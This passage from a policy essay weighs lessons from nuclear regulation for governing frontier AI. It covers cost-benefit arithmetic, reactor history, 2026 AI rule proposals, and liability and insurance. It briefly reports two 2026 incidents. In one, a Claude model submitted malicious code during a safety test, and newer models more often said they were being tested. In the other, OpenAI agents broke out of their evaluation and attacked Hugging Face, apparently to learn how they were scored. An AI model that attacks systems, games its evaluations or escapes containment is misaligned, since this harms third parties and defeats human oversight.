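In the draft, they also calculated how likely an accident would have to be to justify the closures. They assumed that the policy would cost $250 billion over 21 years and that an accident like Fukushima would cost $750 billion, the top of the range they cite. The chance of such an accident in Germany during those years would then have to be one in three. With the lower published costs of the policy, it would have to be between 10 and 25 per cent. One estimate they cite gives a 50 per cent chance of an accident on that scale somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 per cent of the world's reactors,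 so its risk over 21 years would be about 1 per cent or less.

Japan suspended its reactors after the Fukushima accident, and electricity prices rose. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi found that people responded by using less electricity, and that more of them died in very cold weather. Their Cato Institute summary, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, estimates that if this pattern held across the whole country, higher prices probably killed more people within four years than the accident did.

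Their count for the accident includes a projected 130 deaths from radiation and 1,232 from the evacuation. The evacuation, which was meant to protect people, therefore accounts for about nine tenths of the accident's toll. This is evidence that caution can cause deaths, although nobody would have evacuated without the accident.

In both countries, the harm came from a government's reaction to a disaster rather than from regulators' demands for additional safety equipment. The studies support the claim that losing nuclear power is harmful, but they don't show that everyday safety rules caused the loss.

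### What would replace a delayed AI model

When a new AI model is delayed, people usually use the previous model or a competitor's, or do the work without AI. The public loses only the new model's advantage over that substitute. If an existing model detects 90 of every 100 tumours in a set of scans and its successor would detect 92, a three-month delay means that two more tumours in every 100 are missed during those months. Counting all 92 as losses would be the same mistake as comparing a reactor with a blackout instead of with another source of electricity.

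The loss from delaying a new model is much larger when the model can do something that no existing model or person can. It is also larger when a rule holds back every developer, because users then can't switch to a rival. Germany's nuclear phase-out is a closer parallel to a rule that delays a whole generation of models than to one that delays a single product.

Restricting a technology may also leave people relying on a more dangerous substitute. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) found in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* that after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, democracies built far fewer reactors and kept old ones running past their planned retirement dates. Older reactors were more likely to have accidents.

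Something similar could happen with AI. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that newer Claude models attacked less often when it replayed the scenario. A rule that had held back the newer models would have left people using a worse one. But these models also said more often that they were being tested, so they may not behave as well in ordinary use.

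The argument that delaying AI causes deaths, which Andreessen makes most bluntly, depends on what AI will eventually do. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent 1 in 100 of those deaths, a rule that postponed it by a year would lead to roughly 600,000 additional deaths, over 500 times the yearly death toll of Germany's reactor closures.

Nobody knows whether 1 in 100 is the right fraction. Kharecha and Hansen could use measured death rates for coal, but anyone forecasting the lives AI will save has to assume future discoveries. Delaying a model's release also may not delay a medicine by the same amount, since the medicine still has to go through trials. Even so, a small fraction of 60 million is a lot of people, and a regulator who counted only accidents would leave them out.

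### Losses that nobody can make good

The usual objection is that some AI disasters would be irreversible, so ordinary benefits cannot offset them. A government that regrets delaying a model can still allow its release. After Chernobyl, engineers studied the other reactors of the same design and corrected their faults, but if an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

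Deaths caused by delay are also irreversible for the people who die, but society survives them and can change course.

Simple arithmetic strongly supports the objection. A year's delay that results in 600,000 deaths would be worth it if it reduced the chance of AI killing all eight billion people by more than about 1 in 13,000. If AI would have prevented 10 per cent of that year's deaths rather than 1 per cent, the reduction would have to be more than about 1 in 1,300. These sums count only people alive now. Anyone who also counts the generations that would never be born will accept the same delay for a far smaller reduction in risk.

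Opponents of strict rules reply that tiny or invented probabilities should not settle policy. If any imaginable chance of an unlimited loss could justify a ban, a government could ban almost anything. The same reasoning can support the opposite policy, since delay might leave the world without an AI system that would have stopped a deadly pandemic. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary thief who persuades a victim to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward that the thief will almost certainly not deliver.

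This is a good reply to someone who can say only that a catastrophe is possible, but it is much weaker against someone who puts the chance at 1 in 100, because that chance isn't tiny and no accepted method can show that the estimate is wrong. People who call the estimate unfounded also tend to treat the probability as zero, which is just as unfounded.

The reply does make it reasonable to expect those who want a rule to explain how the disaster would happen and how the rule would make it less likely. A three-month review saves nobody if it cannot detect the danger, or cannot stop a release when it does, however great the danger is. On the assumptions above, the delay would lead to about 150,000 deaths.

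### Whether Three Mile Island stopped American nuclear power

In the rival account of nuclear history, accidents and lost trust harmed the industry more than rules did, so strict safety measures at the start protect a technology. The usual example is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. If that accident caused the American industry's decline, the decline should have begun afterward.

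The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) gives the number of reactors that American utilities ordered and cancelled each year:

| Year | Ordered | Cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 41 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 7 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 14 |
| 1979 | 0 | 8 |
| 1980 | 0 | 16 |
| 1981 | 0 | 6 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 |

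Reactor orders collapsed between 1973 and 1975, and 52 of the 100 cancellations came before the year of the Three Mile Island accident. *Three Mile Island* (Hultman and Koomey, 2013) gives a lower share, 40 per cent, because it counts cancellations up to 2010. Even Devanney, who blames regulation, writes in *The anti nukes scuppered nuclear* that nuclear power in the United States was dead before the accident.

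Utilities gave several reasons for the cancellations. They cited lower forecasts of electricity demand for about half of the cancelled reactors, difficulty raising money for 44, and changing or uncertain regulation for 37, but they never gave regulation as the only reason. The Energy Information Administration warned that the stated reasons were not necessarily the real ones. Demand was in fact weak, though. In a 2011 essay on the accident's part in the industry's decline, Koomey and Hultman note that utilities normally aim for 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than they need at peak times, and that by 1975 they had 35 per cent more.

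The accident may still have made the decline much worse. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, point out that utilities abandoned 32 partly built reactors between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the accident. Abandoning a reactor at that stage wastes far more money than cancelling a planned one. The NRC also issued no operating licences for ten months after the accident, while it wrote new evacuation rules.

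But American interest rates peaked at around 20 per cent in the same period, which would have hurt any project that relied on borrowing. Utilities also ordered no new reactors after 1978, so the ones that could still be cancelled were bound to be further along.

Poberejsky and Gex also estimate that, without the accident, the country could have had 200 more reactors and avoided 2.3 million early deaths. To get the number of deaths, they assume that the reactors would have become about three times as powerful and supplied 94 per cent of the country's electricity. Even the figure of 200 reactors is hard to believe, because utilities had ordered only 13 in the four years before the accident.

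The evidence of a backlash is better for Chernobyl. Makarin and colleagues found that reactor building slowed immediately and permanently after the accident, mostly in democracies. They estimate that this slowdown caused the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide through air pollution. Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* quotes their estimate that countries would otherwise have built 389 more nuclear plants.

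Makarin and colleagues warn against taking their estimate of 318 million lost years literally, and they could not estimate how many meltdowns the unbuilt plants might have had. They attribute 141 million of the lost years to the United States, where utilities had stopped ordering reactors eight years before Chernobyl. That part of the estimate probably reflects a decline with causes older than the disaster.

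They also found that the industry's competitors made use of the fear. After Chernobyl, members of Congress who received more money from fossil fuel companies voted against nuclear power more often. In Britain, MPs sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against it.

The rival lesson is therefore mostly wrong about American orders in the 1970s but much more convincing about Germany and Japan, where governments shut working reactors because of an accident. It also needs a qualification, because preventing physical harm may not be enough to protect an industry. The accident at Three Mile Island gave people nearby a smaller average radiation dose than they get from natural sources in two days. By the usual measures it hardly harmed the public, but the industry had assured people that such an accident couldn't happen, and Koomey and Hultman think this did lasting damage to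 its credibility. A company that wants to keep the public's trust has to avoid frightening failures as well as deadly ones, or at least admit beforehand that they might happen.

### AI's accidents and public opinion in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". According to the Los Angeles Times, California sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

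In the break-in, the agents left the setting in which the company had meant to contain them and attacked someone else. That makes one step in the argument that AI could kill everyone harder to dismiss as science fiction, though it doesn't show that the conclusion is true. The agents were still in testing, so a safety case written only for the decision to release a model would have come too late.

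The public was already uneasy about AI by the autumn. In an AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent said too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026), from Our World in Data, cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 per cent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Neither poll shows that the summer's incidents changed anyone's mind. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI than people in Europe and North America.

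Polls like these are poor evidence about whether slowing AI down would do more good than harm. In 2015, 81 per cent of Germans supported a nuclear phase-out that was causing hundreds of deaths a year. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that people notice a nuclear accident because they can trace it to one reactor, whereas no one can trace a particular death to one coal plant's smoke. The benefits lost to a delayed AI model would be at least as hard to see as the deaths from coal.

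The polls are better evidence of what might follow a serious accident. Legislators facing a frightened public would have strong support for strict rules and little time to write them. The Energy Information Administration thought American nuclear regulators had been unprepared to handle safety problems efficiently as they emerged, and its main example was the months after Three Mile Island when they issued no licences. Rules written before an accident can at least give companies time to plan.

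A careful company can't protect itself alone from the effects of another company's accident. German utilities lost their reactors because of an accident at a Japanese company's plant, and an AI developer with a good safety record could lose its market because of an accident involving a competitor's model. Careful developers therefore have a commercial reason to want rules that bind careless ones, provided the rules make accidents less likely.

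## Proposals for AI rules in proportion to the risk

In 2026, a legal scholar, two AI companies and a presidential adviser proposed ways to govern frontier AI. Few of them had nuclear power in mind, but most of their proposals would avoid at least one of the regulatory faults that made reactors more expensive, such as open-ended duties, slow decisions and rules that changed during construction.

### A commission that has to count costs

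Cass Sunstein, like Ro Khanna, took the NRC as a starting point. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026) offered 16 notes he called tentative on the design of a new federal agency. He would prefer five members independent of the president, though he doubts that Congress has the constitutional power to protect them from dismissal. The commission could demand reports from AI companies, make rules, fine companies and issue emergency orders against catastrophic threats. He left open whether it should license models.

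Sunstein writes in a note that the law might generally require the commission to consider costs and benefits when it makes rules. Courts could then strike down a rule if the commission had ignored the benefits the rule would prevent. This would partly offset the lopsided blame that makes regulators cautious. But it might not reach far enough, because the note covers only rulemaking, and American nuclear regulators added many of their demands through guidance and requests about particular plants.

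The calculation also needs probabilities that nobody has. Smakman and Davies (2024), in *New rules?*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, note that uncertainty about AI's benefits also makes the trade-offs hard to calculate. A commission could still work out how much a rule would have to reduce the risk to justify its cost. If a rule costs $1 billion a year and the disaster it addresses would cost $1 trillion, the rule is worth its cost when it lowers the yearly chance of the disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points. Commissioners would have to guess whether the rule does that, but everyone could see their assumption.

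Smakman and Davies also looked at British regulators of medicines and finance, and concluded that giving a safety regulator extra goals such as competitiveness can weaken safety without much public benefit. A duty to count costs is narrower than a duty to promote growth, but a commission under political pressure could easily confuse the two. The White House's proposed policy framework is a more immediate obstacle to Sunstein's agency, because it would promote innovation "without new regulatory bodies", according to the summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

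### Duties above a line

California applies its full set of duties only to large developers of models trained with a great deal of computing power, and New York will do the same from January 2027. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the European Union's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would require outside evaluation of only the most capable models.

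A threshold like this keeps regulators from spending effort on trivial hazards and spares small companies the cost of compliance. But OpenAI did not say where its threshold would be or who would pay for the evaluations. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading of the blueprint, Khan (2026) warns that the requirements could still impose costs on a startup about to enter the top tier.

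Computing power is also only a proxy for danger. If developers learn to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation, it could fall below the threshold without being any safer. An article summarised alongside LawAI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* calls this kind of failure "governance misspecification". A threshold based on capability would track danger more closely, but researchers do not agree on how to measure some of the most important capabilities.

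A threshold also does not limit what regulators can require of the companies above it, so the largest developers could still face an open-ended duty.

### Deadlines and review dates

Under OpenAI's blueprint, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, would evaluate the most capable models before release and have to finish by a legal deadline. If CAISI missed the deadline, the developer could release its model without penalty. CAISI could recommend precautions but could not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and say what it had done about them.

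A review deadline would reduce the pressure that led reactor builders to accept precautions of doubtful value, because a company could disagree without risking an indefinite delay.

Khan objects to "a mandate whose failure mode is automatic permission", under which a company could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. CAISI would be most likely to miss the deadline when several companies released models at once. A draft bill in Congress implies a budget of about $100 million a year, and CAISI would have to compete with AI companies for staff. Khan suggests a limited extension instead, which seems better because the company would still know the longest possible delay. The law would also need to pause the countdown while evaluators waited for the company to answer their questions.

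Anthropic proposed a stricter system the same month, modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests. Such a system offers more protection against a disaster, but it reintroduces the hold point used in nuclear regulation.

Safety standards tend to rise and seldom fall, so a legislature could make each rule expire after, say, three years unless officials justified it again. It could also let a company finish training a model under the rules in force when training began. This would avoid the costliest practice of American nuclear regulators in the 1970s, which was changing the requirements for plants already under construction.

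However, AI may change too much between reviews. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, complains that AI can go from "an amusing toy" to something like a country of geniuses in the several years Congress may take to act. He runs Anthropic, so he has an interest in how the rules turn out, but his complaint applies to any fixed timetable. An emergency power like the one in Sunstein's notes would help, but officials could overuse it and make the rules as unpredictable as before.

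### The executive order of June 2026

The United States has a voluntary version of a timed review. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It requires officials to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

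The order says that nothing in this part authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It sets no penalty for developers that decline to participate.

Officials had considered a stronger plan. Some had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, but even the May draft ruled out compulsory approval, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. That draft allowed the government up to 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but put it off. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order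 on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026).

Critics soon complained that the government was improvising its controls on AI. Nick Gillespie argued in Reason on 24 June that federal controls on Anthropic's and OpenAI's products would hurt consumers. Five days later Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), accused Trump of "shutting down AI". He also argued that Andreessen and his business partner had supported Trump more for access to him than for any policy.

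Neither description fits the June order, which contains no compulsory controls on releases. Officials who wanted to restrict a model would have needed some other legal authority. However, Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the order sets up a substantial system for reviewing models before release, which a later president or Congress could make compulsory.

The order's history gives the critics better support. The government's review period shrank by two thirds in less than two weeks, reportedly after a few phone calls, and more calls could lengthen it again. Companies can't plan around a policy that changes so easily. The nuclear warning is about the cost of strict rules, but unsettled rules can also leave companies guessing what officials will want next.

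### Limits set by elected governments

A published limit on risk would make that kind of bargaining harder. Britain's nuclear taskforce wanted ministers to say how much risk was tolerable, and a legislature could do the same for AI before any company asked for approval. Evaluators would then have a stopping point set by the legislature.

The companies say they want elected governments to decide. OpenAI argues in its blueprint that no single company should set the pace of AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation with "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI.

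Someone has to decide how to measure any limit that Congress sets. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop the measurements with the companies, using data they supply. As Khan points out, whoever defines the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous, so a limit passed by Congress could still reflect the industry's preferences. Definitions can also take a long time to settle. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring companies to report cyberattacks, and four years later officials still hadn't agreed on which attacks must be reported.

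A national limit would not bind developers abroad. To address this, Amodei proposes a deal with China that includes testing before release and a shared speed limit, as LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes.

### Approval before release or liability after harm

Sacks thinks AI companies should slow down voluntarily if they are worried. He was responding to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a September essay that gave two reasons for slowing the growth of AI capabilities: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents suggested what a more capable group of agents might do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet's computing power.

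He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe and to let outside evaluators confirm it, but he did not propose that they stop training models. Anthropic would give evaluators the kind of access its employees have, whatever its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way.

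Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, replied that the easiest course was "for you to agree not to build it". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he accused the companies of wanting an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel". He also opposed any approval process that would replace product liability, which makes a company pay for harm its product causes. In his view, liability and market pressure already discipline AI companies. In a Bloomberg interview, however, he supported some standards for transparency and audits, provided the auditors were truly independent, according to the Chinese news report *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (凤凰网, 2026).

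Others besides Sacks distrusted the request. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the antitrust exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to go public. A slowdown that all its rivals joined could protect its lead.

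Liability has an advantage over approval in avoiding nuclear power's regulatory costs, because there is no inspector to demand more precautions. The company pays for both the precautions and the accidents, so it has a reason to buy only the precautions that are worth their price. This works best under strict liability, where the victim does not have to prove that the company was careless. The European Union will apply strict liability to standalone software from 9 December 2026.

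Where victims must prove carelessness, the company must again guess how much safety is enough. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 American case in which a court faulted a tugboat's owner because the boat had no working radio receiver, although going without one was common practice. A receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo. This comparison is close to the British test of what is reasonably practicable, without the word "grossly". The owner learned only after the loss that the boat should have had a receiver.

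Liability is weakest against the disasters that Amodei fears. If a company worth $500 billion causes $5 trillion of damage, it can pay for at most a tenth, so its shareholders have little reason to worry about the rest. And if an AI system killed millions of people, a successful lawsuit would not undo the deaths.

Sacks and Amodei disagree mainly about how likely such a disaster is. Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the alarm was "becoming a panic". Ordinary lawsuits can deal with most of the harm if he is right, but waiting for them makes no sense if the yearly chance of disaster is anywhere near 1 in 100.

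For now the government has chosen something closer to Sacks's approach. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on 29 September that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

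### How nuclear liability and insurance work

Governments have subjected the nuclear industry to both approval and liability rules. American reactors need a licence, and since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 their operators have also had to carry insurance against accidents.

After a serious nuclear accident, victims generally don't have to prove that the operator was at fault. The operator's insurance pays even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident, which saves years of argument over whom to sue. In return, the law caps what the industry has to pay. An operator buys about $500 million of insurance for each site from a pool of insurers. If the damage is greater, the owners of every American reactor contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion, so each owner can lose money when another is careless.

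The liability cap is small compared with the worst accidents, at about 2 per cent of the $750 billion at the top of the range for Fukushima. Kierans and colleagues note that capping liability does not limit the harm itself.

Insurers also supervise the plants. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, describes how the main insurance pool sends its own engineers to inspect reactors and shares its recommendations with operators. A second insurer, which the power companies own jointly, requires its members to join the industry's safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute once got a company's two most senior executives dismissed by showing the company's board and the NRC its warnings that the company had ignored.

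### Compulsory insurance for AI

Trout proposes making frontier AI developers strictly liable for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable, up to a cap, and would have to buy insurance. He thinks a cap much higher than about $200 billion would make companies do less business without making them more careful.

He gives four reasons for making insurance compulsory. Liability for a catastrophe won't sufficiently deter a company that couldn't pay for it, but the company will notice a premium every year. The companies that get furthest ahead may be the ones that most underestimate the danger, so someone else should estimate it. If every developer has to buy cover, safe companies can't opt out and leave insurers with only the risky ones, which keeps premiums down. He spends longest on the fourth reason, that insurers would supervise developers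 as they do nuclear plants, possibly more effectively than public bodies now could.

At a cap of $200 billion, a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 implies a basic premium of:

$200 billion × 1/10,000 = $20 million

If the insurer thinks the chance is 1 in 100, the premium is $2 billion. An insurer has no record of such disasters, so Trout expects it to model how they might happen, much as nuclear insurers do. Its estimate could still be badly wrong. But unlike a regulator who puts an estimate in a report, an insurer loses its own money if it guesses too low, and a company that makes its model safer can ask it for a lower premium.

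Trout expects insurers to form a pool because the risk is too large for any one of them. He sees the lack of competition as an advantage, since customers can't switch to a less demanding insurer. But it also gives the insurer less reason to limit its demands, and a monopoly that sells compulsory cover can require extra precautions as freely as an inspector can. Trout suggests regulating premiums or letting developers own the insurer jointly. Joint ownership would probably do more to prevent unnecessary precautions, because the owners would pay for them. Even so, the nuclear industry's jointly run safety body often sets stricter standards than the NRC.

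The nuclear precedent is also poor evidence that insurance keeps costs down. The Price-Anderson Act was in force throughout the years when American reactors became expensive. Reactor operators needed insurance as well as a license, and an AI developer could likewise have to satisfy both an insurer and a regulator.

Trout accepts that some losses are too large for any pool and would have governments cover the risks that insurers can't. Developers would pay premiums only up to the cap, and taxpayers would carry the largest losses. No government could compensate anyone for a disaster that killed everybody, and Trout does not claim that insurance can fully replace rules meant to prevent one.
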